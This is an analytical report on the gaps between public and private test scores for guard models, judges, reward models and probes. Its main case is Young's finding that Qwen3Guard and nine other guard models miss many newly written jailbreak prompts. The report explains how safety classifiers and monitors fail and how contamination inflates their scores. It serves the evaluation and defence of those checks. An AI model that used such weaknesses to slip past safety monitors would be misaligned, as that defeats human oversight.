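# Public and private test scores of specialised classifiers and general language models

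## What public and private test scores measure

Qwen3Guard-8B, a model that Alibaba trained to screen chatbot messages for harmful content, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of newly written ones (Young, 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*). The gap could have arisen because the model's training data included the public prompts, or because the new prompts were harder or of a different kind.

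A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as harmful or harmless, spam or legitimate, better or worse. Developers score it by running it on test items whose correct answers they already know. A public test set is one that anyone can download, and therefore train on or tune against. A private test set is one that the developers of the tested model have not been able to see. The public–private gap is the score on the public set minus the score on the private one.

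### Two ways to make a classifier

A specialised classifier learns a single task from labelled examples. Its developers collect inputs, label each one, and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team gathered more than 1.19 million prompts and responses for Qwen3Guard, some labelled by people and others generated by language models. The team assigned missing labels by a vote among several of its own language models, using a small set of human-labelled examples as the reference. It also generated pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording, so that the classifier would not learn to associate a label with a harmless word.

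Many such classifiers produce a score first and a decision second. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set this out for a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it reads). The probe *f* turns the activations *X* into a single number, and a function σ squeezes that number, plus a constant *b*, into the range from 0 to 1. The probe flags the input if

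σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ

where τ is the threshold. Training fixes *f* and *b* by making the scores match the labels. The threshold comes afterwards. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms on a separate batch of data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, unrelated requests.

A prompted general language model does the same job as a specialised classifier without being trained for it. The developer writes an instruction in plain language, appends the text to be classified, and reads the classification from the model's answer. Kramár and colleagues did this with three Gemini models and needed no threshold because the answer was already a decision. Eight alternative instructions brought no significant improvement.

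OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is never given the policy it enforces and has to infer it from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. The classifier can therefore learn peculiarities of those examples, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes. A prompted model is given the policy as text, so developers can change the policy by editing that text. The gpt-oss-safeguard models fall between the two, because OpenAI trained them further to interpret whatever policy a developer supplies. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies a set of such policies, written as prompts. Giving a model the policy does not guarantee a better score, as OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform the gpt-oss-safeguard models.

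A model can be a specialised classifier even if it is built like a general language model. The version of Qwen3Guard that Young tested was built from a general language model and receives written instructions with each input, but it counts as a specialised classifier because it was trained on about a million labelled examples.

Four kinds of classifier recur in the research on these gaps. Guard models screen the inputs and outputs of a chatbot or agent, usually against a fixed list of risks, though some, such as Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, also accept categories that the user defines, according to *TRACE* (2026). Judges are language models that grade or compare other models' answers, and may be prompted general models or specialised ones. To make a specialised judge, developers collect instructions, answers and verdicts, choose a format, such as grading one answer or picking the better of two,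 and train an open model on the result, according to Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and give each answer a single score for quality. In the standard formulation, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) follows, the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that the first is the preferred one. Probes classify a language model's activations, and need the least computation of the four because the monitored model has already computed those activations.

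### Accuracy, detection rate, false positive rate and AUC

The counts below are invented. A guard model has scored 1,000 prompts, of which 200 are harmful.

| Score | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 60 | 32 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 30 | 160 |
| below 0.2 | 10 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags 160 of the 200 harmful prompts, a detection rate of 80%, and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The model correctly flags 160 prompts and correctly passes 760, so its accuracy is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never flagged anything would score 80% on the same prompts.

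Lowering the threshold to 0.2 without changing the model raises the detection rate to 95% and the false positive rate to 25%, and reduces accuracy to 79%. At 0.8, the same model catches only half of the harmful prompts and falsely flags 1% of the rest.

AUC, or "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, defines it as the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table's 200 harmful and 800 harmless prompts form 160,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. If pairs in the same band count as half a success, the harmful prompt ranks higher in 149,560 of them, which gives an AUC of about 0.93. If every score fell on some new kind of data but the order stayed the same, AUC would not change, even though a guard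 model with a fixed threshold would start to miss harmful prompts.

Guard-model developers often report F1 instead, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. In the table, with the threshold at 0.5, both are 80%, so F1 is too. Published F1 scores can depend heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and its users decide whether controversial counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest model reached an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another public test set, it scored higher in strict mode, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. The headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses the better mode for each test set. Using either mode for every test set would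 have given an average of about 86. Users have to choose a mode without knowing which one will suit the messages they receive.

### What a random split can and cannot measure

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose among versions and set the threshold, and keep the test set for a final measurement. They separate the parts because a model may have memorised the examples it trained on. According to Google's course page *Datasets*, the parts traditionally come from splitting one original dataset.

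Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that a test set drawn at random from a distribution *D*, the process that generates the labelled examples, gives an estimate of a model's error rate on *D* as a whole. The estimate improves as the test set grows, but there is no such assurance for examples generated by another process. For example, if a team gathers its harmful prompts from one website in one year and splits them at random, the phrasing typical of that website will appear in both the training and test sets. A high test score then means that the classifier handles prompts from that website in that year, but provides no evidence about whether it handles others.

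Huang and colleagues noted in 2024 that specialised judges had matched GPT-4 or its predecessor on their own test sets, but that developers had mostly built those sets in the same way as the training data. Some researchers guard against this problem by holding out an entire dataset instead of a random sample of items, which is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. Kramár and colleagues took a similar but more limited approach, making sure that every test set differed in kind from the training and validation data. Some types of input, such as very long prompts, appeared only in the test.

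### Three things called a private test

In contests on Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the best predictive model, "private" test items are usually a hidden portion of the same pool as the public ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes how Kaggle shuffles the test items, divides them into a public and a private part, and releases them all without labels, so that contestants cannot tell which part an item belongs to. Contestants submit predictions for every item. The public score appears on a leaderboard at once, while the private score stays hidden until the contest closes, when it decides the winner. One contest on photo quality, which Blum and Hardt (2015) used in *The Ladder*, had 12,000 test items, 3,600 public and 8,400 private.

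When a contest splits its test data at random into public and private parts, a gap between the two scores can only come from chance or from contestants fitting their models to the public score. The gap tends to be small, and across 120 contests Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of such fitting. Its effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy, even among the best entries. Most of the exceptions had an explanation. For example, the hosts of a contest on decoding brain signals had divided the test data by person instead of at random, and another contest had only 100 items in its private part.

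*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) reports a larger average difference, 5–10%, but it includes contests of a different design, where the private score came from events that had not yet happened. In one of these, Kaggle scored the submitted models on the later closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks. In another, on Walmart sales, many leading teams had scaled their forecasts up by a few per cent to match the trend in the public period. The trend broke in June 2016, and they dropped down the ranking. Although both designs use the word "private", the gaps they produce between public and private scores have little in common.

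A private test can also be a newly written set, like the 145 prompts behind Young's 33.8%. A model trained before the items were written cannot have trained on them. But whoever writes the items also chooses their subject, style and difficulty, and a lower score may reflect those choices as much as any weakness that the public set concealed. A new set also stops being private once it is released, and Recht and colleagues released theirs with their paper.

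An organisation can also test a classifier on its own traffic. Kramár and colleagues, for example, included user traffic, stripped of personal details, in the harmless data that their probes should not flag. This is the most relevant test for the organisation concerned, since it measures performance on the traffic the classifier is meant to handle. However, another company with different users might find a different gap between the public score and its own, or no gap. The data are also less private if the organisation built the classifier itself, because its developers could look at the test items, and only their own discipline in keeping training and test data apart prevents them from fitting the classifier to the test.

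### Dividing the gap

One further measurement makes these gaps much easier to interpret. A matched fresh set consists of new, unpublished items made by the same recipe as the public test set: the same sources, the same instructions to the people who label, the same mix of classes. With a score on such a set in hand, the gap divides into two parts:

public − private = (public − matched fresh) + (matched fresh − private)

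The gap between the public and private scores is the sum of two differences, because the score on the matched fresh set is subtracted once and added back once. The first is the difference between the public set and the matched fresh set, which are alike except that the developers could have seen only the public one. This difference is therefore evidence of contamination, meaning test items or close copies of them in the training data, or of tuning, meaning repeated choices between versions of a model according to their public score. The second is the difference between the matched fresh set and the private set. The developers could have seen neither, so this difference comes from the data themselves.

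In an invented example, a classifier scores 92% on a public set, 90.5% on a matched fresh set and 74% on a private set. Of the 18-point gap between the public and private scores, 1.5 points are the difference between the public and fresh sets, and 16.5 are the difference between the fresh and private sets. Removing every leaked item from the training data would do very little for this classifier, but training on examples more like the private set might help a lot. If the fresh-set score were 76%, the two differences would be 16 and 2 points, and the sensible conclusion would be to stop trusting the public score. If the private set is easier than the fresh set, the second difference is negative and can hide a large first one.

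Both brackets carry sampling error, because every score comes from a finite number of items. If each invented set held 1,000 items, the first bracket would be 1.5 points, give or take about 2.5, which is compatible with no contamination or tuning. The second would be 16.5 points, give or take about 3.3, which is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller sets have larger margins of error. Young gives a margin of 8.2 points either way for 145 prompts, while Recht and colleagues, with 10,000 new images, had a margin of at most one point.

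The identity adapts a decomposition by Recht and colleagues, who compared a model's error *L* on an old test set *S* with its error on a new one, *S*′:

*L*<sub>S</sub> − *L*<sub>S′</sub> = (*L*<sub>S</sub> − *L*<sub>D</sub>) + (*L*<sub>D</sub> − *L*<sub>D′</sub>) + (*L*<sub>D′</sub> − *L*<sub>S′</sub>)

Here *D* and *D*′ are the processes that generated the two sets. The first term is the effect of adapting a model to the old test items, the second is the effect of different data, and the third is sampling error. Measuring *L*<sub>D</sub> directly would take unlimited test data, so the matched fresh set provides an estimate of it.

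How well a private test set can stand in for a public one depends on how closely their data match. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes new test sets for two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by following the original procedures as closely as the documentation allowed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Years of tuning against the old images don't seem to explain the drop, since the models kept almost exactly the same order on the new sets, and the later, better models, which had had the most opportunity to adapt, lost less than the early ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the original ImageNet scores came back almost exactly. They concluded that their new images were slightly harder. A gap of 11 points between public and private scores can therefore come largely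 from differences in the data, if the two test sets were not built in quite the same way.

On Kaggle, the private set is a random portion of the pool, so it is itself a matched fresh set, and only chance would make its score differ from that of another matched fresh set. When the private set consists of newly written items or an organisation's own traffic, the gap between public and private scores can combine two differences, one between the public and matched fresh scores and one between the matched fresh and private scores. Separating them requires a third score, from a matched fresh set. Young had no such set, so the 57.2-point gap between 91.0% and 33.8% cannot be divided this way. Young grants that it could reflect memorised test items, differences in the data or several other things.

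## How the make-up of the two test sets creates or hides a gap

The same classifier can score differently on two test sets. One set may have harder items, less reliable labels, a different answer format, too few items to give a stable score, or a higher proportion of harmful items. Young published the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each set, which is enough to correct for differences in that proportion.

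### The share of harmful items

Accuracy combines two rates, weighted by the share of harmful items, *h*:

accuracy = *h* × detection rate + (1 − *h*) × (1 − false positive rate)

The last factor, 1 − false positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the classifier lets through, called harmless accuracy below. If a classifier is equally good at catching harmful items and passing harmless ones, *h* does not affect its accuracy. Most guard models are better at one than the other, so their accuracy is closer to whichever rate has more weight.

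In Young's public set, 800 of the 1,300 prompts (62%) are harmful, compared with 135 of 145 (93%) in the new set. A guard model that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of almost 32 points, even though it treats every prompt the same way. A model that flagged everything would score about 32 points higher on the new set.

The label mix can also hide a failure. Suppose a classifier passes 98% of harmless items in both sets, but catches 90% of the harmful items in the public set and only 75% in the private one. If 80% of the public items and 20% of the private items are harmful, its accuracy rises from 91.6% on the public set to 93.4% on the private one. This can easily happen when an organisation tests on its own traffic, where harmful messages may be rare. If one message in a hundred is harmful, a drop in the detection rate from 90% to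 30% lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points.

F1 has a different weakness. It falls when harmful items become rarer, even if the classifier catches the same share of harmful items and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, F1 is 80% when a fifth of the prompts are harmful. When one prompt in fifty is harmful, wrong flags outnumber correct ones by three to one and F1 is 38%. The detection rate, the false positive rate and AUC do not depend on the share of harmful prompts, so they are safer to compare across test sets.

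### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young tested ten downloadable guard models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, including a community version of Meta's LlamaGuard. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests; OpenAssistant, a dataset of ordinary conversations; and two collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a chatbot break its rules. Young wrote the 145 new prompts for the study. Each model classified every prompt once, and a set of rules turned each answer into a verdict.

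Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. The new prompts made up only a tenth of the test, so this pooled score largely hid how badly the model did on them. Young gives separate public and private scores for nine of the ten models, and all nine scored lower on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points. Young thinks guard models have been fitted to the patterns of public benchmarks, possibly through contamination, and that buyers should judge them by how well they generalise instead of by overall accuracy. By that standard, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is the best of the nine because it has the smallest gap.

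The study has limits, most of which Young states. It used few new prompts, and their author may have favoured styles that seemed likely to succeed. It tested only open models, using single messages in English, and the rules for reading the models' answers may have produced errors.

Young does not report detection rates for the two sets separately, so the rates in the table below were calculated for this report from the study's published figures. The calculation assumes that the public set contains 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and that the new set contains 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. The rows in the study's table of sources add up to 610 harmless prompts, but the total given there is 510. The calculation uses 510 because the study's table of error rates supports it. The calculation also assumes that each model is equally accurate on harmless prompts in both sets, because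 the study gives only one figure per model.

LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, detected about 22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and 19% of those in the new set. It classified 51.1% of the 1,300 public prompts correctly, or about 664. These included 97.3% of the 500 harmless prompts, or about 486, which leaves about 178 of the 800 harmful ones. On the new set, it classified about 36 prompts correctly. Nearly 10 of these were harmless, which leaves about 26 of the 135 harmful prompts.

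| Guard model | Public accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Reported gap | Harmless accuracy (%) | Public detection rate (%) | New detection rate (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 65.7 | 50 | 49 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 64.1 | 59 | 50 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 97.3 | 22 | 19 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 95.9 | 34 | 25 | 9 |
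| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 88.0 | 83 | 44 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 94.3 | 49 | 23 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 89.8 | 49 | 19 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 91.8 | 84 | 38 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 91.2 | 91 | 30 | 61 |

(The last three columns are the new calculation. The differences were rounded after subtraction.)

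The label mix created most of the reported gap for three of the models. Without its effect, LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3, ShieldGemma-9B's from 28 to about 9, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's from 6.5 to about 2. All three are more accurate on harmless prompts than on harmful ones, so a test set with a smaller share of harmless prompts lowers their accuracy whatever the harmful prompts are like. Qwen3Guard's gap grows slightly, from 57 points to 61. Averaged over the nine models, the gap falls from 32 points to 25.

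The formula for accuracy shows why the effect differs so much between models. With the same harmless accuracy on both sets, the gap splits into two terms:

gap = (*h*<sub>new</sub> − *h*<sub>public</sub>) × (harmless accuracy − public detection rate) + *h*<sub>new</sub> × (public detection rate − new detection rate)

The first term is the effect of the label mix. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, it is 0.32 × 75, or about 24 of the 26 points. For Qwen3Guard, it is practically zero because the model was equally accurate on harmful and harmless public prompts.

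The assumption about accuracy on harmless prompts has little effect on the large gaps, because the new set has only ten harmless prompts. Even if Qwen3Guard had wrongly flagged all ten, it would have caught at most 36% of the new harmful prompts. The calculated overall detection rates are also within about half a point of those Young reports.

### Difficulty, labels and chance

Five of the nine models still lose between 26 and 61 points of detection rate, which is too much for the label mix or chance to explain. The new prompts were harder than the public ones, but the public prompts also varied widely in difficulty. Across all models, Young reports error rates of 77% to 97% in five categories of new prompts, 55% and 57% in the two public jailbreak collections, and 9% to 28% in the categories of JailbreakBench. The gap between the easiest and hardest public prompts is therefore about as large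 as the gap between the hardest public prompts and the new ones. The study would have found a much smaller gap between public and new prompts if its public set had contained only jailbreak collections. At least seven of the ten models failed on each of 291 prompts, and at least half of these prompts were public, since only 145 prompts were new.

Some of the labels are open to dispute. By the study's count, the 135 harmful prompts include ten borderline cases and ten about mental-health crises. The published examples include a question about household safety and a customer's plea for a late refund. A guard model that passes such a prompt may be applying its own list of risks correctly. Young reports a kappa of 0.89 for agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that the annotators applied the same rule, but the models may have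 learned a different one. The borderline and crisis prompts explain little of the largest gap, however, because dropping all twenty would raise Qwen3Guard's detection rate on the new prompts from 30% to 35% at most.

A small gap can also be a sign of a weak model. A model that decided by tossing a coin would score about 50% on both sets and have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B is not far from this. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got only 66% of the harmless ones right. Young suggests that this model or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be the better choice where new kinds of attack are likely. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B has a reported gap almost six times as large, but it caught 44% of the new harmful prompts and got 88% of the harmless ones right. Many operators would prefer the 8B model, because a guard model that gets a third of harmless requests wrong is hard to use. A low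 public score leaves a model little room to fall, so the gap is hard to interpret without the private score.

Chance adds a further uncertainty, which is larger for a gap than for either score alone. For scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on separate sets of *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, the 95% margin of error of the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B this gives 6.5 points, plus or minus 8.6, so it may have no gap. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, the new prompts. Unlimited public prompts would reduce the margin only to 8.1 points, whereas four times as many new prompts would roughly halve it. The differences in detection rate have margins of 7 to 9 points. The differences for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and both LlamaGuard-3 models are smaller than their margins, and ShieldGemma-9B's is barely larger. The true margins are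 likely to be wider, because the formula treats every prompt as an independent draw. Young's new prompts come in a few families with a common style, and a model that misses one prompt in a family will probably miss others.

### The format of the answer

For reward models, the format of the test changed along with its content. RewardBench, the most widely used test of these models, shows a model two answers to a prompt and checks whether it gives the better one a higher score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a successor on which models score about 20 points lower on average. In five of its six domains, the model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.

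The change from two options to four could explain part of the drop. Take a reward model that prefers the correct answer in 95% of pairs. If its three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%. They are not independent, because the same correct answer appears in all three, and a model that scores that answer too low may get every comparison wrong. The model would score 95% if its errors in the three comparisons always fell on the same prompts, and 85% if each error fell on a different prompt. The change in format therefore lowers this model's score by between 0 and 10 points, so at least half of a 20-point drop would have to have another cause.

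*RewardBench 2* also takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased messages by real users, while its predecessor reused prompts from existing benchmarks. Three of its domains are new, and some domains are much harder than others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in the published ranking, scored 98.4% at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones but 66.3% at checking whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction.

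The headline score also depends on how the domains are weighted. It is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 160 items on precise instructions count for as much as the 495 on relevance. The best model's headline score is 84.1%, but it would be close to 89% if every item counted equally.

*RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.97 between scores on the old and new versions of the benchmark for 17 reward models that its developers trained. Harder questions and a stricter format would produce this pattern by lowering every score while leaving the order much the same. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, and the paper mentions tuning to the first version as a possible reason.

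A guard model's accuracy can depend on the instruction template that surrounds each prompt. Young ran five of the models on all 1,445 prompts with seven different templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Nemotron-Safety-8B gave no readable verdict in 13% to 21% of its answers when the template was not its own. The study counts these answers as wrong, but in a working product their effect would depend on whether the surrounding software blocks or passes a message that has no verdict. Two teams that test the same guard model with different templates, or with different rules for unreadable answers, can therefore get different results on the same prompts.

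### The dispute over ImageNetV2

Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set, than on the original, and researchers have long debated whether the two sets match. To find out how much the choice of images mattered, Recht and colleagues drew three sets of 10,000 images from the same pool of candidates. The sets differed in selection frequency, the share of paid online workers who picked an image when asked which pictures showed a given object.

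| How the researchers chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from one website, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Even so, the choice of images alone changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks they tested, excluding the earliest designs.

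The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set in the first row of the table should have been no harder, yet scores on it dropped. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so every measured frequency was partly due to chance. The candidates for the new set came straight from a photo-sharing site and were mostly less clear than the ImageNet pictures, which had already been through one selection. When seven out of ten workers picked a candidate, its true frequency was probably lower than 0.7, whereas an ImageNet picture with the same result was more likely to have a true frequency above 0.7. Matching images on their measured frequencies therefore systematically paired harder new images with easier old ones.

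Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins rigged to land heads with a pile of fair coins. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The recorded flips of these fair coins are identical to those of the rigged coins, and only new flips would reveal the difference.

They also worked out a simplified model of the bias. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the images follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the unselected pool. The constants α and β describe how selection frequencies vary within the pool. The bias shrinks as more workers judge each image, but never fully disappears. In their illustration, where both constants are 2, 29% of the set follows the unselected pool with ten workers per image, and 9% with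 forty.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Adjusting for these measurements reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the remaining chance error in them reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from the selection of images. The rest might come from tuning to the old test set, real differences in the data, or further flaws in the matching, such as some workers selecting images more readily than others.

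The correction also weakened one argument against tuning as a cause of the gap. Before the correction, each point that a model gained on the original set corresponded to about 1.13 points on the new one, so later models appeared to lose less than early ones. After it, the figure was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, which is too close to 1 to show an advantage for either group.

Another explanation for the same drop is that ImageNet accepts only one label per photograph, though many photographs show several objects. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images and 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid label, the drop for 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than one point. They concluded that the drop is largely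 due to the scoring.

That conclusion depends on the difference between 48% and 16%, which may be too large. The two figures come from separate relabelling projects, and a project that finds more valid labels makes its set easier to score well on. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each set, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, put the shares at 34% and 30%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later relabelled the original images more thoroughly in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that 33% had several valid labels. If that share is right, a fair comparison would restore some of the drop that the more lenient scoring removed.

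Volkov and colleagues also looked for wrong labels in ImageNetV2. They took images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. On the original images, this shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it contradicted the official label 11.2% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess means that at least 436 of the 10,000 images are mislabelled. This estimate is too high if the new images are harder, because the models will then also share more mistakes. The corrections for selection, multiple labels and wrong labels cannot be added together because they overlap, since fewer workers will select a cluttered or mislabelled photograph.

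Correcting a test set's labels raises some models' scores more than others'. Volkov and colleagues judged about 12% of the original ImageNet labels to be incorrect. When they scored models against their new labels, accepting any valid one, the accuracy of three prompted general models rose by 5 to 6 points, and that of four specialised classifiers by at most 1.2. This is probably because a classifier trained on ImageNet learns how the dataset is labelled, including some of its mistakes, and repeating those mistakes counts as correct under the old labels. On images with a single valid label that differed from the old one, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02, the most accurate of the specialised classifiers, 36%. Where the old and new labels matched, EVA-02 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%. Over all the images, the new labels cut EVA-02's lead from 18.8 points to 13.7.

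## Test items in the training data and tuning against public tests

A public score can also rise because the developers had access to the test items. The training data may have included the items, or the developers may have tuned the model to raise its public score.

### How test items get into training data

Teams that build a small classifier usually pool many public datasets, and these datasets borrow from one another. A team can leave out a benchmark's test items and still train on them because another dataset in the pool contains verbatim copies. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) discloses that a compact guard model's training data overlapped in this way with one category of attacks in S-Eval, a public test set, and with part of a Russian test set for prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an AI system reads).

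A general model's training data includes verbatim copies of test items from the web, where questions, solutions and discussions of both are public. A leaked item probably helps a general model less than it helps a classifier. A classifier trains on pairs of input and label, so a leaked item usually includes its answer, and the classifier often trains on the same pair several times. A web page may show only the question, and it is one page among the trillions of words in a general model's training data.

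Paraphrased items are harder to notice. Builders of small classifiers often expand their data by having a language model reword their examples. If they split the data only after doing this, rewordings of the same prompt end up in both the training and the test set. Among general language models, the best-documented recent case is Soofi S, a German-English model from a consortium of German research institutions. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that its training data had included reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German.

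The team had meant to include reworded training portions of 25 benchmarks, and its software chose what to include by the name of each portion. GPQA has no training portion, but its publishers released the whole test as a single file with the hosting site's default label, "train", so the software included it. The software included three other benchmarks by the same mistake, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model. People outside the project found the GPQA questions by reading the published dataset. Droste and colleagues then withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison and released a corrected dataset.

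Synthetic data can contain test items even when nobody has deliberately copied or reworded them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) released Skywork-Reward, a pair of reward models trained on 80,000 preference pairs, and the larger one took first place on the RewardBench leaderboard. Some of the pairs came from Magpie, a method in which a language model receives an empty conversation and writes the user's message. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's developers, reported that the data overlapped with the benchmark. He thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama 3.1, the model that generated the messages, on some of the same prompts. If so, the prompts passed from a benchmark into a general model, then into synthetic data, and from there into a specialised classifier.

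Training and test data can also overlap because both draw on the same source. Two safety datasets that sample the same log of chatbot conversations will share prompts, even if neither team has seen the other's work. Reward-model benchmarks are particularly prone to overlap because, according to *RewardBench 2*, most of them take their prompts from existing evaluations. The problem affects general models wherever a benchmark consists of public material. For example, SWE-bench turns old bug reports from open-source projects into programming tasks, and many developers train models on those projects' code.

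### How much leakage can add to a score

Let *c* be the share of test items that leaked, *M* the model's accuracy on those items and *A* its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − *c*) × *A* + *c* × *M*

and the inflation, meaning observed accuracy minus *A*, equals *c* × (*M* − *A*). If a fifth of the items leaked and the model gets 95% of them right but only 75% of the others, its observed accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 79%. The leak has added 4 points. Perfect recall of the leaked fifth would have added 5.

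*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its guard model detected 80.6% of all S-Eval attacks, 99.6% of those in the contaminated category and 78.4% of the 9,000 others, so the category raised the overall rate by 2.2 points. Leakage may not account for all of that increase, because the attacks in the category may be easy to detect anyway, and removing them changes the mix of attacks in the test.

Young raised contamination as a possible reason for Qwen3Guard's collapse on new prompts, where its recalculated detection rate fell from 91% to 30%. For contamination alone to explain the fall, the model would have to detect only 30% of the public prompts that had not leaked. Even if it caught every leaked prompt, the equation would then be

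0.91 = (1 − *c*) × 0.30 + *c* × 1

which gives *c* = 0.61 / 0.70, or about 87%. Roughly 700 of the 800 harmful public prompts would have to have leaked. If the model caught 95% of the leaked prompts instead of all of them, the share would be 94%.

Leakage on that scale is possible. Developers who add a public dataset to their training data usually add all of it, and 700 prompts would be less than a thousandth of Qwen3Guard's training examples. The weaker assumption is that the public prompts would have been as hard as Young's new ones for a model that had never seen them. The ten guard models together scored much higher on the public prompts. If Qwen3Guard would have caught 75% of them without any leak, contamination accounts for 16 of the 61 points, and the difference between the prompts accounts for the other 45. Even those 16 points would require 64% of the harmful public prompts to have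 leaked.

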